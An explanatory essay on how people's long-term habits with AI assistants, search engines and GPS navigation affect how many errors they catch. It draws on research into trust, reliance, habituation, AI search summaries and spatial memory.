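# How users' learned habits with AI assistants change which behaviors are safe

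## Why the safety of a behavior depends on the user's habits

People who use an AI assistant for months or years change how they phrase requests, how much of the output they check and which tasks they hand over. These habits affect safety because the harm an answer does depends partly on what the reader does with it. An assistant behavior that is safe with new users can therefore be unsafe with experienced ones, and vice versa.

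Suppose someone asks an assistant for five published studies on the side effects of a drug, and one of the five references it returns does not exist. A user who looks up each title before using it will discover that one paper is missing and lose a few minutes, but a user who pastes the same list unchecked into a leaflet for patients will distribute an unsupported claim.

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues found both kinds of reader when they surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 (*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, 2026). One respondent, who had received references that did not exist, always checked. Another had checked at first but came to trust the responses more after long use. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes and 24% said rarely or not at all. The survey collected self-reports at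 a single time, so it doesn't show how many people gradually stopped checking. If many do, answering without a caveat becomes more dangerous even if the software stays the same.

### Trust, reliance and habituation

The terms for this problem predate chat assistants and come from research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory control. Lee and See (2004) reviewed that research in *Trust in Automation* and stressed above all the distinction between trust, which is an attitude, and reliance, which is a behavior. A person trusts an assistant when they believe it will perform well, and relies on it when they act on its output.

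Trust influences how much people rely on a machine but doesn't fully determine it. An operator may trust a machine but not have time to switch it on. People can also rely on a machine without particularly trusting it. One of Kelley and colleagues' respondents had never checked an AI result and said this was out of laziness. *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a 2025 doctoral thesis from Eindhoven, combined repeated experiments with interviews of logistics staff who had used an AI planning tool for several years. It found that trust and reliance changed differently over time. It also found that familiarity made people more tolerant of the system's errors, though not always appropriately.

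Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand. Lee and See call too much trust overtrust and too little distrust. The task matters a good deal with assistants because the same program translates letters, cites case law and does arithmetic, and a user who has learned to trust its translations can easily extend that trust to its citations.

Overreliance means acting on wrong output when the person could have caught the error. In a 1997 paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley classed overreliance as "misuse" and the neglect of automation that would have helped as "disuse". A standard example of misuse comes from the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

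Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, measured both failures among doctors. For each of 30 cases, a doctor made a diagnosis alone, saw advice from a simulated AI, and then made a final decision. After learning the right answer, the doctor rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When the AI was wrong and the doctor had first chosen a different diagnosis, doctors switched to the AI's diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. But doctors with low trust rejected correct advice 68% of the time, compared with 40% otherwise. The groups were small, about 20 doctors per condition, and the link between trust and switching is a correlation. Still, simply lowering trust looks like a poor remedy, because doctors may then reject more correct advice.

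Habituation does not require a change of belief. *Habituation to pain*, a review of laboratory studies, gives the usual definition, in which a response weakens because the stimulus repeats, not because the senses or muscles are tired, and can recover over time. With AI assistants, the stimulus is a signal, such as a warning, that is repeated without consequence. Someone who no longer notices the line "AI can make mistakes" may still fully agree with it.

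### Expected harm per use

A short formula ties these ideas together:

*expected harm per use = chance of error × (1 − share of errors caught) × cost of an uncaught error*

The share of errors caught is the fraction of the system's mistakes that the user notices before they do harm. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), a theoretical paper, likewise treats the final output as wrong only if the AI errs and the person checking it misses the error.

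In a hypothetical example, an assistant makes errors in 10% of its answers and its users catch 60% of them, leaving 4 uncaught errors per 100 answers. The developer then halves the error rate to 5%. Users notice that the assistant is nearly always right and check its answers less carefully, so they catch only 10% of its errors. That leaves 4.5 uncaught errors per 100 answers. If each uncaught error does as much harm as before, the assistant now does more harm overall, even though it makes half as many errors.

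The break-even point in this example is a catch rate of 20%, at which 4 errors slip through as before. Relaxed checking can undo only part of a large enough technical gain. Users who caught 60% of errors missed 40%, and the share they miss can grow only to 100%, which is two and a half times as much. Any improvement that brings the error rate below 4% therefore leaves them better off even if they stop checking altogether. For users who once caught 90%, the share missed can grow tenfold, so relaxed checking is likely to outweigh a technical gain mainly where people used to check well.

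Users check less as accuracy rises, partly because each check is less likely to find an error. At a 5% error rate, 19 checks out of 20 find nothing wrong. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates how long a well-informed worker would check, weighing the time spent checking against the loss from errors that get through. Under the model's assumptions, the rate of uncaught errors settles at κ/(c − R), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there, c is the loss from an uncaught error and R is the time it takes to repair an error, all in minutes. With κ = 5, c = 600 and R = 10, the rate is about 0.85% of drafts. The system's own error rate is not in the formula, so until the system is good enough to use unchecked, improving it makes the work faster but does not reduce the rate of uncaught errors.

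In the invented example, then, a well-informed worker who let 4 errors per 100 through at the old error rate would still let 4 through at the new one, catching 20%. To let 4.5 through, the worker would need to be only slightly overconfident, believing the error rate to be about 4.4% when it is 5%. In Lijo's model, a worker who thinks the system errs one-tenth as often as it does lets through ten times as many errors as a well-informed one, provided they still check at all. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) reports a compatible result from a different model, in which a more capable AI can lower what the person and the AI achieve together if people overrate its capability, but the gains hold if they judge it accurately.

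These are models, and Lijo's experiment tested AI reviewers, not people. Some human evidence supports the central step. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters and found that raters with AI assistance corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 low-confidence questions, 76 of which the model had answered wrongly. People who saw the model's output on these questions adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. The experiments show that people can catch fewer of an AI's errors when they see its answer. Neither followed anyone for months, so we don't know whether a year of seeing such answers lowers the catch rate further.

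The formula leaves out a lot. It has no term for benefits, though the relaxed users in the example may save hours in exchange for slightly more errors, and could reasonably prefer that trade. It counts harm per use, so people who use an assistant ten times as often can suffer more in total even as each use gets safer. It also treats all uncaught errors as equally harmful. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 11% of those who answered said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. People who check this way catch absurd errors but miss plausible ones, so even if they catch many errors, most of those may be ones that would have done little damage. Some harms also involve no error, since a person can lose a skill or grow painfully attached to a program even when every answer is correct.

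### Four behaviors and what they require of the user

An assistant that might be wrong about those five references has several options, and each works only for a user with certain habits.

The assistant can answer with only the list of titles. Any error then goes uncaught unless the reader looks the titles up, so this is safe if the reader will do that or if the assistant is almost never wrong.

An assistant can warn or hedge, either with a standing notice or with a specific doubt about one reference. The reader then has to notice the caution, take it seriously and know what to do about it. Kelley and colleagues asked people to mark phrases they liked or found helpful in sample notices. Respondents favored plain instructions to verify the results and disliked general reminders that AI makes mistakes. The researchers advise against repeating such reminders to regular users but note that newcomers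 may need them more often. People can heed a notice they dislike, though, and the survey did not test whether anyone went on to check. Warnings can also be false alarms, which Parasuraman and Riley name as a common cause of disuse. They blame designers who ignore how rare the danger is. If an assistant puts the same caution on every answer and 95 in 100 are right, the caution doesn't help the reader identify the five that are wrong.

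Asking for confirmation matters most when the assistant can act, for example by inserting the references into the leaflet itself. Waiting for approval protects users who read the request and can tell a good one from a bad one, but it only adds a click for users who approve everything by reflex.

Finally, the assistant can hand the task back by telling the user to search a medical database. This replaces the assistant's error rate in the formula with the user's. The user has to know how to run the search and be willing to do it rather than give up or ask a less cautious program. Someone who last searched a database three years ago may do worse than the assistant would have.

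### How a population of users changes

When an assistant's users check less this year than last, one possible reason is that individuals have grown complacent, with the same person learning to check less between January and December. The average also falls if the first users were programmers who tested everything and the people who joined later test less. This is cohort change, and it can happen without any individual changing their habits. Other users grow up with the tool, and a student who has never compared sources by hand has no earlier habit to return to. Demographers call differences of this kind birth-cohort effects, which *An Assessment and Extension of the Mechanism-Based Approach* links to the formative experiences that a generation shares.

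New users can account for much of what looks like a change in behavior. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) analyzes browsing data in which ChatGPT sessions per active household tripled between October 2024 and July 2025. The spread to more households accounts for 65.5% of that growth, heavier use per household for 14.9%, and the two together for the rest. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied 11,905 users of Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. Messages across all users became markedly more complex, but individuals' habits, which seem to settle early, changed only about a third as much. Most of the shift came from newcomers who differed from earlier users. Both studies cover how much people ask and how they ask, so they do not show whether individuals keep checking the assistant's output.

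Companies often have a snapshot of everyone who used a product in one week, sorted by how long each person has used it. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (Anthropic, 2026) includes one for Claude, the company's AI assistant. Conversations were successful about 5 percentage points more often for people who had signed up at least six months earlier than for the rest, with Claude itself judging success. The gap was about 3 points among people doing the same narrow task, and 4 with further controls for model, country and type of use. This fits the idea that people learn by doing, but, as the company acknowledges, it also fits the idea that early adopters were more skilled from the first day.

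A user's tenure equals today's date minus the date they joined, so data from a single week cannot separate the effect of a year's practice from the effect of having joined a year ago. Adding data from other weeks helps less than one would hope, because the software and the news about it also change with the calendar date. Epidemiologists have the same problem with age, period and birth cohort. Any two of these determine the third, and *The unrealized potential* explains that ordinary regression therefore cannot separate their effects.

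A snapshot also omits everyone who quit, which produces survivorship bias. In another invented example, 50 careful users who catch 60% of errors join alongside 50 trusting users who catch 10%, so the average is 35%. Checking is tedious, so 30 of the careful users leave within the year, compared with 10 of the trusting ones. The 60 who remain catch about 27% on average. A chart by tenure would show experienced users catching fewer errors than new ones, even though nobody's checking had changed.

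The explanation matters for design. If individuals relax with practice, an assistant could behave differently toward a person in their second year. If newcomers are simply less careful, that adjustment would protect the wrong people. (Whether to design for present users or for those that years of use would produce is a further dispute.)

An experiment can isolate what individual users learn. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured "ads blindness", the tendency of users to stop clicking on ads after seeing many poor ones. Google split users at random, showed the two groups different ads for about three months, and then showed both groups the same thing. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from the earlier exposure. A developer could test warnings the same way by showing them to a random half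 of new users for three months, then giving everyone identical answers and counting who opens the sources. Random assignment prevents differences among the people who join from biasing the result, but the result could still be biased if the warnings drive a particular kind of person away. This kind of experiment isn't possible for people who grow up with an assistant, because no company can assign children to a world without one, so researchers can only compare generations.

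## Web search: from comparing results to accepting the first answer

A search engine that returns ten links leaves the user to decide which page to open and whether to believe it. Of the four behaviors, this is closest to handing the task back, and it works best for people who compare the links before choosing. Asking for confirmation hardly comes up, because a search engine rarely acts on the user's behalf. In 2024 Google began placing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above the links on many results pages. A summary is a direct answer, and a reader who stops there doesn't compare the links. But many users compared very little even before the summaries appeared.

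### Trust in rank

Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues (*In Google we trust*, 2007) tested how far people follow the order of search results. They tracked college students' eye movements during ten search tasks. One group saw Google's results in their original order. Without being told, a second group saw the top two swapped and a third saw all ten in reverse. The students strongly favored links near the top, even when the short descriptions under the titles were less relevant. Students who saw worse rankings looked through the results more carefully but still succeeded less often.

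*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005), an earlier paper by an overlapping team, reports clicks by position for the same three orderings. The team recruited 22 students for this part of the study and got usable eye-tracking data from 16. None of the students suspected any tampering. Separate judges decided which abstracts looked most promising. When students in the normal and swapped groups clicked just one of the top two links, they chose the better abstract 34 times out of 36 if it came first, but only 9 times out of 24 if it came second. Students in an earlier phase looked at the first two abstracts about equally often, so they hadn't simply overlooked the second one. The results are limited, however, to a few dozen clicks from a small group of students.

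Two other teams ran similar experiments. Keane, O'Brien and Smyth (2008), in *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?*, gave 30 science students in Dublin an imitation of Google that showed results in either the normal or the reversed order. Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, repeated Pan and colleagues' experiment in April 2016 with 25 students in Germany. Their participants' first clicks went as follows:

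| Result and where it appeared | Keane and colleagues | Schultheiß and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Google's first result, at the top | 70% | about 80% |
| Google's first result, at the bottom | 10% | about 50% |
| Google's tenth result, at the top | 41% | 10% or less |
| Google's tenth result, at the bottom | 2% | 0% |

The Dublin students often took whatever came first. The German students spent more than twice as long on the reversed pages as on the normal ones, and about half of their first clicks still went to the best result, at the bottom of the page. This comparison can't show whether people learned to search better in the decade between the studies, because it can't separate learning from differences between the two groups of students. Most of the German students were studying library and information management or something close to it, and may have taken courses in web searching.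 The tasks and queries also differed.

Position also affects clicks outside the laboratory. In an April 2016 test covering about 295,000 search sessions, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, swapped the second and third results for about half the visitors to its own search. According to a summary on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's task tracker, the second position drew more clicks than the third whether or not the results were swapped.

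The reason people favor the top results is less clear. Joachims and colleagues attribute it to "trust bias", meaning that users have learned from experience that the engine usually puts the best page first. Keane and colleagues prefer "satisficing", in which people read down the list and stop at the first result that seems good enough. They point out that people also favor the top items in plain text lists. Neither experiment followed anyone over time, so the idea that years of good rankings taught people to click the first result remains an inference.

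The two explanations suggest different remedies. Telling users how the ranking can fail might help if they trust it too much. But users who just want a good enough page may believe the warning and still click the first link.

### Why an error at the top does more harm

A bad page does harm only if people open it. In the Dublin experiment, moving Google's tenth result from the bottom of the page to the top raised its share of first clicks from 2% to 41%. If that result contained a false claim and half of the people who opened it believed the claim, about 20 of every 100 searchers would be misinformed with the result at the top, compared with 1 with it at the bottom.

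That comparison assumes that both sets of readers catch errors equally well, but the first set probably catches fewer. Someone who clicks a lower link has usually looked at the results above it. In a study by Joachims and colleagues, students who clicked the third result had first looked at the first abstract 74% of the time and the second 83% of the time. Before clicking the first result, they had looked at the second abstract 57% of the time and the third 30% of the time. So a reader who opens a false page at the top has often seen less that might contradict it.

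In *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, Guan and Cutrell (2007) found that people searched for longer, and were less likely to find the right result, when it was low on the first page. Ranking a bad page first therefore also makes people less likely to find the good page it displaces.

People can open a page without believing it. *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) reports three experiments in which participants chose a result for Covid-19 queries, then rated how trustworthy one or more of the results seemed. Rank made no difference to the ratings of accurate information, and participants strongly distrusted misinformation even when it ranked high. This suggests that rank affects which pages people rely on more than which pages they trust. But the experiments prompted participants to judge trustworthiness, which a hurried searcher may never do. A plausible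 mistake also raises less suspicion than a Covid-19 rumor.

Users' habits also affect the ranking, because search engines adjust their results partly according to what people click. Joachims and colleagues proposed a rule for learning from clicks: if a user skips the first two results and clicks the third, the engine should treat the third as better than both. In the main phase of their study, such inferences agreed with human judges about 81% of the time, not far below the 90% agreement among the judges. But the rule provides no information when a user always clicks the first link, because there is nothing above it to skip. Keane and colleagues warn that with cruder rules, a page that reaches the top may stay there because its position attracts clicks. Comparing results therefore helps other users a little, and a bad ranking should be harder to correct when fewer people do it.

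### Remembering where to find facts

Some users catch an error without comparing results because it contradicts what they already know. People who search all the time will catch fewer errors this way if they stop learning facts.

In 2011 the psychologists Sparrow, Liu and Wegner published four experiments in *Science* that seemed to support two claims, as Hesselmann (2020) summarizes them in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*. The first was that people who expect to have access to information later remember less of it, but remember better where to find it. The second was that hard questions make people think of the internet. To test the second claim, the researchers gave students easy or hard trivia questions and then asked them to name the color of words on a screen while holding a six-digit number in memory. Students were slower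 to name the color of computer-related words such as "Google", especially after hard questions, as if the words were distracting them.

The second claim has not held up well. A large project repeated 21 social science experiments from *Science* and *Nature*, and 8 did not replicate, according to the Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018). The color-naming experiment was one of the 8, although the new version had 234 participants and the original about 46. Sparrow objected that the project had shown each word several times, asked for the memorized number only once per block of words, and used outdated computer terms. The project's leaders had asked the original team for materials and received none. Hesselmann then ran a version that met these objections, with new words such as "smartphone" and a new number before each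 word. He tested 117 people and analyzed the data from 89. Those data were about five times as likely if the effect did not exist as if it did.

The 2018 project did not test the claim about memory, which later work has supported under one condition. Schooler and Storm (2021), in *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*, confirmed that people remember less of what they save on a computer than of what they delete, but only if a practice round had shown them that saving worked reliably. When the practice round showed that saving was unreliable, the difference disappeared. The effect of saving on memory therefore depended on what people had learned about its reliability, and they learned this in a few minutes.

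People also remember less when they rely on a screen for information they could memorize. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, participants copied patterns and could look back at the original as they worked. Relying on the screen made them faster, but they remembered the patterns less well.

The available meta-analysis doesn't show how much less a regular searcher remembers, because it averages very different outcomes. Gong and Yang (2024), in *Google effects on memory*, combined 35 comparisons from 22 articles, with 30,889 participants, and reported a "moderate" overall effect. The comparisons measured memory, brain activity and people's confidence in their own intelligence, among other things. Individual results ranged from a large effect in the opposite direction to one more than five times the usual threshold for a large effect. Gong and Yang also left out unpublished work, and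 null results tend to go unpublished.

The more reassuring half of the original claim, that people at least remember where to look, is less certain. *Digital amnesia* (Fabrizio, Lurie and Westerman, 2026) reports seven preregistered experiments with 892 students, some of which tested whether taking a screenshot of an artwork has any benefit that offsets the harm to memory. Students remembered the artworks they had captured much less well than those they had only looked at, and they were no better at remembering which ones they had captured. However, saving a picture differs from looking up a fact, and the experiments were not designed to repeat the 2011 study.

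The finding that survives is that people remember less of what they expect a reliable machine to keep for them. This may have little to do with search. The British Psychological Society noted that the 2011 study did not involve the internet, and that writing facts in a notebook or telling them to a friend might have had the same effect. The experiments also did not test whether people who remember less catch fewer errors, though this seems likely in some cases. Someone who has never learned the usual dose of a drug will not notice when a search result gives the wrong one. But that person might not have learned the dose even if search engines did not exist.

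### From keywords to questions

Early search engines mainly matched the words in a query to the words on web pages, so writing a polite full sentence added little. Users could see this because results pages highlighted the matching words, and they settled on short queries that read more like index entries than questions. When Keane and colleagues ran their experiment, queries were typically two words long, so they told participants to use no more than two.

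This habit suited a list of links. The query "ibuprofen pregnancy" could be about safety, dosage or an overdose, but ten links can cover several of these, and the user picks. A system that answers directly has to choose one interpretation. If it chooses the wrong one, a hasty reader may apply a correct statement about early pregnancy to the eighth month. Full questions reduce that risk because they include more detail about what the person needs. They also lend themselves to a single reply, so a user who asks "Is ibuprofen safe in late pregnancy?" has less reason to look at a second page.

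Google gave direct answers before it had AI summaries. Gleason, Hu and colleagues describe results pages that add other components to the plain links, including "featured snippets", passages that Google extracts from a website. The wording of a query now strongly affects whether an AI summary appears. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) covers 68,879 searches that 900 US adults made in March 2025. A summary appeared for 8% of searches of one or two words and 53% of those with ten words or more. The figure was 60% for searches that began with a question word such as "who" or "why".

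People who get used to asking chat assistants full questions, and then do the same in a search box, will therefore see more AI answers without choosing to. It is uncertain how many people have made this change. The shift among Bing Copilot users described earlier came mostly from newcomers, and Pew's data cover only one month, so they can't show whether Google queries have grown longer.

### AI summaries and clicks on sources

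When a summary appeared, Pew's participants clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They clicked a source cited in the summary on 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with a summary, compared with 16% of pages without one.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the summaries, because they appear more often on questions, many of which have short answers that would have needed no click anyway. Pew also reran each search some weeks later to see what the page contained, and counted a click only if the address matched a link on the rerun page, so it probably missed some clicks on links that had since disappeared.

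A 2026 field experiment avoids the first problem because it randomly assigned who saw AI summaries, so differences between the questions people ask can't explain the gap. Agarwal and Sen, two professors, recruited more than 1,000 people in the United States to install a browser extension that left Google unchanged for some of them and removed the AI summaries for others. Each person took part for two weeks between January 7 and February 10, and PPC Land, a marketing news site, puts the two main groups at 396 and 374 users. In ProMarket, the researchers report that a summary reduced clicks on ordinary results by 39.8% and increased searches without any click by 34.5%. Pew's figures imply a similar drop in clicks, of a little under half.

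Figures for the whole market show a similar pattern but are weaker evidence of its cause. The UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an analysis in which as many as 68% of US Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click to a website. That count includes searches with no AI summary.

### Whether an unopened source protects the reader

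Pew found that 88% of summaries cited three or more sources. These citations help readers check a summary only if they open the sources, and few do, given the 1% figure.

Readers open a cited source on about 100 of every 10,000 visits to pages with a summary. If 5% of the summaries contain an error that the cited source would expose, 500 of those visits involve an error. Readers who open sources regardless of whether the summary is right will check about 5 of the wrong summaries and catch 1% of the errors. If they opened a source only when the summary was wrong, they would catch 100 of the 500 errors, or 20%. At this error rate, they could catch more only by clicking more often. At the current click rate, they could catch every error only if 1% of summaries or fewer were wrong and they knew which ones.

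The 5% is invented, and readers have other ways to check a summary. Some of the 8% who clicked an ordinary result may have been checking it, and others may have searched again, so the total share of errors caught could be much higher. But those readers could have done the same if the summary had cited no sources.

A citation can help even someone who never opens it. A person who sees that medical advice comes from Reddit, one of the three most-cited sites, can discount it. Citations also let journalists and researchers check summaries on everyone's behalf. The risk is that a respectable name makes readers trust a summary more without making them any better at catching its errors. Government sites made up 6% of the sources cited in summaries and 2% of those in ordinary results, but a summary can misstate a government page as easily as any other.

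Sources may also get worse if readers stop opening them. The Indian School of Business' *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic* raises the question of who will keep producing information if readers no longer visit the sites that publish it. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Business Insider lost 55% of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025 and cut 21% of its staff. Google introduced its summaries only in the last year or so of that period, so they can't account for the whole decline. Still, if publishers employ fewer people to research and correct their articles, the summaries will draw on worse material, and readers who do click will find less to check them against.

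### Whether fewer clicks mean more uncaught errors

People may click less because the search engine's answer is good enough. Someone who wants to know how many ounces are in a pound gains nothing by opening a website.

Users' trust in the ranking was also largely justified. When Keane and colleagues scrambled the order of results and asked a separate group to sort them by relevance, the group's rankings agreed closely with Google's. In the normal condition of Joachims and colleagues' experiment, judges found the first abstract at least as promising as the second in 65 of 85 cases. A user who always clicked the first result would have done slightly worse than a careful user but saved time on every search.

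Even without a summary, Pew's participants clicked a result on only 15% of visits, and a click doesn't mean that anyone compared sources. Many of those who clicked presumably opened one page, found an answer and left, so any error in that answer would have misled them. A summary that draws on three or more sites may be more reliable than that single page, but it could be worse for someone who used to compare several pages.

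MediaCat reports in *Study: Google AI Overviews slash clicks by 40%* that users with summaries in Agarwal and Sen's experiment were no more satisfied than users without them. That counts against the idea that summaries serve people better, though users who are equally satisfied after fewer clicks may have saved some effort. Satisfaction is also a poor guide to accuracy, because someone who has just accepted a wrong answer doesn't know it's wrong and may be satisfied with it.

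Neither Pew nor Agarwal and Sen measured how often the summaries were wrong or what people believed afterwards, so we can't tell from the drop in clicks whether people now believe more wrong answers. To find out, researchers could modify the experiment. They would again hide the summaries from a random half of the participants, then ask everyone what they had concluded from a sample of their own searches and check those conclusions against the facts. If the group with summaries did as well as the other, clicking less would not have made its members less accurate. If it did worse, comparing its wrong answers with the summaries it saw would show how many of the errors came from them.

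## Satellite navigation: following directions and losing the map

A search engine shows other links below its first answer, but satellite navigation, or GPS, usually gives drivers one instruction at a time, such as "turn left in 200 meters", and they have a few seconds to decide whether to follow it. Many drivers have used it since the 2000s, so there has been more time to observe the effects of long use than with chat assistants. Drivers may lose the ability to find their own way, and they may stop looking for evidence that an instruction is wrong. Either change could make a wrong instruction more dangerous.

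### Mental maps and learned turns

*GPSBench* (2026) traces the distinction between route knowledge and survey knowledge to Siegel and White (1975). Route knowledge is a sequence of actions tied to landmarks, such as turning left at the church and then walking straight to the bridge. Survey knowledge is a mental map, with the distances and directions between places. If roadworks close the street to the bridge, a person needs survey knowledge to work out a detour.

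*Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) describes two strategies for finding one's way without help. In the spatial memory strategy, people learn where landmarks lie in relation to each other and build a mental map. This strategy depends on the hippocampus, a brain region that also supports memory for events. In the stimulus-response strategy, people learn to make a particular movement at a particular place. It depends on the caudate nucleus, which also supports habits such as riding a bicycle.

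Turn-by-turn directions resemble the stimulus-response strategy because they pair a place with a movement. A driver can follow them perfectly without knowing where the destination is or how today's route crosses yesterday's, so the driver gets no practice using a mental map.

Drivers using GPS may not learn the sequence of turns very well either. In *Assessing the Effect of a Visual Navigational System on Route-Learning*, a 2021 experiment, ten people drove a route with GPS and eleven drove it with minimal spoken directions from the experimenter. On a later test drive, the GPS group took the correct action at 71% of intersections and the other group at 84%. Drivers who know the device will announce the next turn have little reason to remember it.

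Ishikawa and colleagues found something similar among pedestrians in 2008. According to the British Psychological Society, people the researchers had shown the routes arrived faster and stopped less often than people using GPS or a paper map, and GPS users did worse than map users. The researchers suggested this was because people were unfamiliar with the technology, the small screen could not always show both the walker and the destination, and people stared at the screen instead of their surroundings. Unfamiliarity probably matters less now.

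All this concerns routes people traveled with GPS. It would matter less if they could still learn a new place normally with the device off.

### Thirteen drivers, three years later

Dahmani and Bohbot tested this with 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove at least four days a week in Montreal. They used detailed questions to estimate how many hours each person had ever used GPS, and had them find their way through two virtual mazes without GPS.

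In the first maze, 12 paths led out from a central platform, with pyramids, mountains and other landmarks in the background. Participants saw the paths in neighboring pairs and learned which path in each pair held an object. They could remember that the object was a bit to the right of the pyramids, or remember to go left when they saw the pyramids. Both methods worked until the researchers paired the paths differently. The objects stayed where they were, but a path once on the left might now be on the right, so people who had learned only a movement tended to go wrong. Fewer errors at this stage indicated a mental map.

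The second maze had eight paths. Participants collected objects from four open paths, then had to find the rest in the four paths that barriers had blocked. Afterwards they drew the maze and explained how they had solved it, and the researchers recorded which landmarks the participants had noticed and used.

Dahmani and Bohbot invited all 50 participants back about three years later, but the follow-up was unplanned and only 13 came. The researchers compared these 13 people's GPS use since the first test with the change in each of their scores. An asterisk marks the correlations they count as significant.

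| Score | Correlation with lifetime GPS hours (50 drivers) | Correlation of change in score with GPS hours since first test (13 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| First test with new pairs | −0.22* | 0.05 |
| Second test with new pairs | −0.08 | −0.68* |
| Map drawing | −0.22* | −0.52* |
| Landmarks used | −0.21* | −0.32* |
| Landmarks noticed | −0.26* | −0.57 |

The correlations among the 50 drivers are weak. A correlation of −0.22 means lifetime GPS use accounts for about 5% of the variation in scores. The follow-up correlations are much larger, but they don't all match the first round. On the tests with new pairs, lifetime use was correlated with worse results only in the first round, and use between the two sessions was correlated with decline only in the second.

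Dahmani and Bohbot conclude that GPS use probably caused the decline in memory, partly because people who used GPS more had a steeper decline. An alternative explanation is that people with a poor memory for places use GPS more. They argue that such people should then rate their own sense of direction lower, and heavy users did not. The correlation between lifetime hours of GPS use and self-rated sense of direction was 0.07. In the follow-up, people who had used GPS more did not report a significantly greater decline in their sense of direction.

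This argument works only if people can judge their own ability, and in this sample they mostly couldn't. Self-ratings were unrelated to performance in the second maze. In the first maze, people with high self-ratings learned faster but then made more errors with the new pairs. Self-ratings would therefore have missed poor navigators who relied on GPS but thought their sense of direction was average.

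The follow-up is also too small to rule them out. The correlation between GPS hours and the change in self-rated sense of direction was 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.92 to 0.98. This interval is compatible with almost any relationship, including a strong one in the direction that would undermine the argument.

Some of the main results are less certain than their reported significance suggests. Dahmani and Bohbot calculated their confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the same 13 people. For a correlation of −0.52 in a group this size, with two other variables held constant, the standard formula gives an interval from about −0.85 to 0.12, which includes zero. The interval for the −0.68 correlation, calculated the same way, excludes zero. Seven of the 22 follow-up correlations were significant, when chance would produce about one, but the measures overlap, so a few unusual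 people could have affected several at once. The researchers caution against strong conclusions and call for a larger study.

### Larger samples and weaker links

*GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 23 studies and pooled the results of 18. GPS use correlated at −0.18 with knowledge of the environment and −0.25 with self-rated sense of direction. Its correlation with wayfinding, meaning how well people reach their destinations, was 0.07 and not significant. Most of the wayfinding experiments let people use GPS during the test, so they don't show how well people find their way without it. The reviewers judged about 69% of the studies to have a moderate or high risk of bias.

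The results depended on the kind of study. All five correlational studies of environmental knowledge found that people who used GPS more knew less. Of six experiments that had people travel with or without GPS, two found that GPS users learned less, two found that they did better on at least one measure (though in one of these, people could still use GPS during the test), and two found no difference. We would expect this difference between correlational studies and experiments if poor navigators tend to choose GPS, but most of the experiments were too short to show the effects of years of use. Miola and colleagues think poor navigators use GPS more and that this use further weakens their ability.

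Only one study in the review besides Dahmani and Bohbot's followed people over time. Fajnerová and colleagues (2018) had people navigate with GPS in augmented-reality glasses for about three hours a week, and after three months found no significant effect on wayfinding or on judging directions. The reviewers rate the experiment's risk of bias as high, and three months is short compared with the years people spend driving.

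In *How is GPS used?*, Topete, He and colleagues (2024) surveyed 249 people, mostly students, who reported using turn-by-turn directions less the better they knew a place, even if they thought they had a poor sense of direction. They most often used GPS to check travel times and traffic, which no mental map can supply. In a laboratory test with 61 of the participants, those who felt more dependent on GPS were worse at learning the layout of a virtual campus, with a correlation of −0.34. The link between learning the layout and how often they used turn-by-turn directions was weaker and not significant.

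These habits are less reassuring than they seem. People can drive a familiar commute on a kind of autopilot, which Dahmani and Bohbot attribute to the stimulus-response strategy. People use GPS most in unfamiliar places, where they would otherwise have to build a new mental map.

More recent work has not settled whether GPS use weakens people's sense of direction or a weak sense of direction leads people to use GPS. Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues (2025), in *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, studied 895 drivers in the United Kingdom aged 65 or over, about 82% of whom used GPS. More frequent users rated their sense of direction lower but did no worse on tests of orientation and memory. The researchers suggest that these drivers may have developed their skills before GPS became common. If so, the result is weak evidence about people who learn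 to drive with GPS. The study also measured each driver only once, so it cannot show which came first.

Researchers can control how much people practice navigating, at least for short periods. In *Hippocampal vascularization is associated with greater efficiency*, a 2025 study, 38 older adults spent three weeks finding places shown on a map of a medical campus in Magdeburg, Germany, while a control group of 20 walked the same distance without navigating. Assigning people to use or avoid GPS for three years would be much harder.

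### Crashes and strandings in the news

*Understanding "Death by GPS"* (Lin, Kuehl and colleagues, 2017) examines serious navigation failures using English-language news reports from 2010 onward, because police forces and safety agencies had no suitable records. The researchers found 158 separate incidents, in which 52 people died. These included 90 crashes, 31 cases of people getting stranded or stuck and 25 long detours. In the rest, people drove on the wrong side of the road or trespassed.

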